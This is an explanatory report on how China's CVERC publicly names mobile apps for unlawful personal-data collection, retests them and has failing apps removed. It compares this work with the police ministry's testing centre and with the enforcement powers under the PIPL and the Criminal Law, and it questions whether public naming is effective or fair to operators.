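CVERC retests the apps on each list and reports the result in its next notice. According to the notice of 24 November 2026, which 内蒙古新闻网 reprinted, 27 of the 84 apps listed in October still had problems, and the platforms distributing those 27 had already taken them down.

The operator is supposed to correct the app between the two tests, but the notices set no deadline. From July to November 2026 the lists came out 29 to 40 days apart, and CVERC had to retest within that time, so operators had about a month at most. Nothing else happens automatically to a newly named app. According to IT之家's *72款App涉违规收集个人信息被通报，含爱回收、平安证券等微信小程序* (2026), the July notice announced no specific measures against its 72 apps, although the campaign provides for strict treatment of serious cases and of operators who refuse to make corrections.

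### Retest results

| Apps retested | Result published | Still failing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 (the list before July's) | 9 July 2026 | 28 | 39% |
| 72 (July list) | 14 August 2026 | 24 | 33% |
| 82 (September list) | 26 October 2026 | 24 | 29% |
| 84 (October list) | 24 November 2026 | 27 | 32% |

The table does not include the 75 apps from August. Their retest result should be in the September notice, but the copy on 凤凰网 leaves it out. 中国经济网's *82款移动应用违法违规收集信息 南京银行旗下App登榜* (2026), which dates the notice to 23 September, does not give it either.

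Across the four results, 103 of 309 apps, or one in three, failed again. July's rate was the highest, but the later rates differ by only a few apps and show no clear trend.

CVERC does not name the apps that fail the retest, so users cannot learn from the notice that a store has removed an app they have on their phones. Removal from a store does not normally delete installed copies. The notices also do not specify whether every store removes the app or only the one where CVERC obtained it. They set no period for the removal and do not explain how an operator can get its app back, so there is no reason to assume that removal is permanent.

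Removal makes little difference for some entries. CVERC obtained the two SDKs it named in September and October from official websites, and apps that already contain them keep running the same code even if the download page disappears. If Pinduoduo stopped selling the Zhuangyuanlang study device, the devices children already have would not change.

A pass means only that CVERC found no remaining problem when it retested the app. CVERC does not disclose whether it repeats the whole test or checks only the original faults. A later update can also bring a fault back, for example by adding an SDK that the privacy policy does not mention. Operators may have withdrawn some of the apps that no longer count as failing instead of correcting them.

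### Apps and companies that come back

A named app's outcome can rarely be traced. DJI's store app and StepFun's assistant are both missing from the three lists after August, which is consistent with either a pass or a removal.

The mini-program 英语朗读宝, an English reading aid, is the only product whose exact name appears on more than one of the four lists from August to November. In August CVERC cited it for notifying users poorly at first launch and for data collection that its privacy policy did not itemise, according to the copy of the list in 扬子晚报. In November CVERC cited only the second fault, so the operator had apparently fixed the first.

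If the mini-program failed the retest after August, WeChat should have removed it, but CVERC found it on WeChat again between 16 October and 9 November. It may have passed the retest and later broken the same rule again, it may have failed and returned after a removal, or WeChat may never have removed it.

Other services come back as a different product:

- **健康160**, a medical booking service, was on the August list as a WeChat mini-program with weak security. In September CVERC named its Android app for weak security and for offering no way to withdraw consent. The November list has 160医护, which appears from its name to be the same company's app for medical staff, again with weak security.
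- **The First Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University** had its mini-program on the September list, for poor notice and for sharing data without separate consent. What appears to be its phone app, 掌上中山一院, followed in November for undisclosed collection.

Such cases show a limit of the retest, which covers only the listed product, not the company's other products. They do not prove that an operator ignored a warning. CVERC began testing for the September list on 29 July, more than two weeks before it published the August list, so 健康160 may have had no warning before the second test.

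### The police ministry's part

The MPS helped to launch the campaign that CVERC's notices cite. Its own testing centre and CVERC share the National Cybersecurity Notification Center as a channel, but CVERC also has its own. 中国经济网 found the September list on CVERC's WeChat account, while the copy on 凤凰网 credits the Notification Center. These links show that CVERC and the police work within the same campaign, but not that the police choose the apps or commission the tests.

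The MPS testing centre follows the same procedure as CVERC, with a retest and removal by the platforms, but the share of apps that still have problems varies more. On 30 October 2026 it reported problems in 15 of the 42 apps on its previous list (36%), according to 扬子晚报. On 3 December it reported them in 5 of 35 (14%), according to 法治网. The centre also reported five removals in August 2025. MLex's *China flags 38 apps for illegal personal data collection, usage* (2025) says the centre itself pulled those apps from stores, but the 2026 notices attribute removals to the distribution platforms.

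The centre takes longer to publish than CVERC. It finished testing for its October list on 11 September, 49 days before publication, and for its December list on 8 November, 25 days before publication. It also tests iPhone apps, which CVERC's last four lists do not include. Ten of the 35 apps on the October list and four of the 40 on the December list came from Apple's App Store.

Four names appear on lists from both bodies within about five weeks of each other, but the products do not always match.

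| Name | CVERC's test | MPS testing centre's test | Same product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 魔方星球 | November: version 6.8.0, Yingyongbao. Undisclosed collection, weak security | December: version 6.8, Yingyongbao. Collection or use without consent | Yes, though possibly a different build |
| 国铁吉讯 | November: WeChat mini-program. Poor notice, undisclosed collection | December: version 4.1.1, OPPO's store. Collection or use without consent, incomplete details of data sharing | No, a mini-program and a phone app |
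| 五星智投 | September: version 1.31.0, PC下载网. Undisclosed collection | October: version 1.32.1, Baidu's store. Collection or use without consent | Same app, different version |
| 诊股宝 | September: version 1.4.13, 17178下载站. Undisclosed collection | October: version 1.3.1, Apple's store. Collection or use without consent | No, apparently an Android and an iPhone app |

魔方星球 is the closest match. CVERC's entry has a build number that seems to contain a date, 5 November 2026, while the MPS testing centre gives only "6.8". Even so, the MPS testing centre found that the app collected or used data without consent, but CVERC did not cite it for collecting data before consent, although its November list has a heading for this.

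The MPS testing centre finished its tests 16 days before CVERC published its November list and 12 days before CVERC published its September list. The operators had seen neither body's findings when the second body tested their apps. The second listing was therefore not an escalation after the first in any of the four cases, and the overlap looks more like duplicated work, at least for 魔方星球 and 五星智投.

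### Who can order corrections, fine companies and investigate crimes

CVERC can test an app and publish its findings, but it has no power of its own to order a correction, impose a fine or suspend a service. The PIPL gives those powers to the government departments responsible for protecting personal information. The CAC coordinates them, and the MPS and MIIT act within their own fields. Article 61 also requires these departments to organise tests of apps and publish the results. CVERC's work is of this kind, though its notices do not identify who commissions the work.

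Under Article 66, a department can warn the operator, order it to correct a violation, confiscate its illegal income, and make it suspend or end an app's service. If the operator refuses to correct the violation, the department can also fine it up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, departments at provincial level or above can fine the operator up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover, and can suspend its business or ask the licensing authority to revoke its licence.

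An operator is fined for an ordinary violation only after refusing to correct it. A CVERC listing is not a formal order, so an operator whose app fails the retest has probably not "refused" in the legal sense unless a department has also ordered a correction. This may be one reason the notices report removals but no fines.

The CAC can act more directly. *Regulator takes action against apps for illegally collecting, using personal data* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the CAC ordered 82 apps to be removed or corrected. It ordered the removal of four because they had not published their rules for collecting data. In November 2026, CVERC cited six apps for a similar fault, having no privacy policy, but it could only name them and test them again.

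Since its amendment in January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has left the penalties for most violations of personal data rights to other laws, mainly the PIPL. It still provides penalties for companies that neglect their network security duties, and the police can enforce these.

The police handle criminal investigations. Under Article 253-1 of the Criminal Law, people who illegally obtain, sell or provide personal information face up to three years in prison, or up to seven in especially serious cases. The usual thresholds start at 50 items for the most sensitive data, such as records of a person's movements, and 5,000 for ordinary data. An app operator could be prosecuted under this article for secretly selling its users' location records, but not for having an incomplete privacy policy.

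Chinese police solved more than 40,000 cases involving personal information between 2020 and 2024, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026). They also penalise companies without bringing a criminal case. 第一财经's *2026年个人信息保护系列专项行动取得阶段性成效* (2026) links to a September 2025 report on a police penalty against the fashion house Dior, whose customer data had leaked. That case appears to have started with the leak.

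The notices and the campaign's published results show no police penalty that began with a CVERC listing. There may be some, but CVERC does not report what happens to an app after the retest.

### The campaign results of August 2026

On 19 August 2026 the authorities published results for the whole campaign, which had begun in April. 新华网's *2026年个人信息保护系列专项行动取得阶段性成效* (2026) reports that the CAC, MIIT, the MPS and other departments checked more than 20,000 apps and SDKs. They pressed the operators of more than 4,000 to complete corrections, publicly named more than 1,100, and removed or otherwise penalised more than 400.

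These totals are not broken down by agency, and "otherwise penalised" does not show how many companies paid a fine. CVERC's July and August lists contain 147 apps, about 13% of the 1,100. The two notices report 52 removals, also about 13% of the 400. Both percentages assume that the official totals include CVERC's cases, and they would be higher if its earlier lists from the campaign were added.

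Public naming is also the less common approach. Even if every named app was among the 4,000, the authorities dealt with roughly 2,900 others without listing them publicly.

Besides the campaign's app tests, officials looked for data risks at more than 90,000 companies and institutions in education, transport, health and finance, and had more than 12,000 problems corrected. The police targeted leaks, the resale of data and company employees who sell it.

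### Does public naming work?

The retest results are the best evidence that naming apps works. Two-thirds of the apps no longer fail after about a month, apparently without a fine or a court case. Naming also takes the state little effort, and the publicity can be unwelcome for a large company. When CVERC listed a loan mini-program in September, China Economic Net (中国经济网) named its operator, the Bank of Nanjing, in the headline and noted that the bank is a listed company and one of China's 21 systemically important banks.

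But the retest results cannot show how much of the improvement is due to publicity. Operators may also fix problems because they fear removal, and a private warning might work just as well. All 30 operators that the agencies reprimanded directly in April 2019 fixed their problems. That was a small group with serious violations, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that public naming works better.

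The longer-term effect is even less certain. Only one exact name recurs among the 327 entries from August to November, which could mean that corrections usually last, or that CVERC moves on to new apps and seldom rechecks those that have passed. One named product, 英语朗读宝, had the same fault again three months later.

The publicly known penalties are also mild. If the security researcher Yan Huaizhi is right that most violations are deliberate, an operator may find it profitable to keep violating the rules until CVERC names its app, then fix the app before the retest. CVERC does not disclose how it selects apps, so the risk of being caught is hard to judge, and a listed company may be no worse than a competitor that CVERC never tested.

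Naming apps this way may also be unfair to their operators. Before a Chinese authority imposes an administrative penalty, it must tell the company the facts and legal grounds and hear its defence. CVERC's notices mention no such step and include no replies from operators. Press coverage can then broaden the accusation beyond what CVERC found. CVERC groups several faults under one heading on poor notice and does not specify which of them it found in the Bank of Nanjing's mini-program, but 中国经济网 attributes all of them to it.

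Legal commentary tends to report the lists without assessing their effect. *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025), a monthly newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, lists 33 apps that the MPS named in July 2025 alongside CVERC's list for that month, but does not discuss whether naming them changed anything.

According to the newsletter, the communications regulator in Jiangsu province named six apps that had not been corrected and set a deadline for fixing them, while the Cyber Security Association of China listed 12 apps whose improvements were complete. CVERC could publish both kinds of list from its own retests, so users would know which apps had been fixed.
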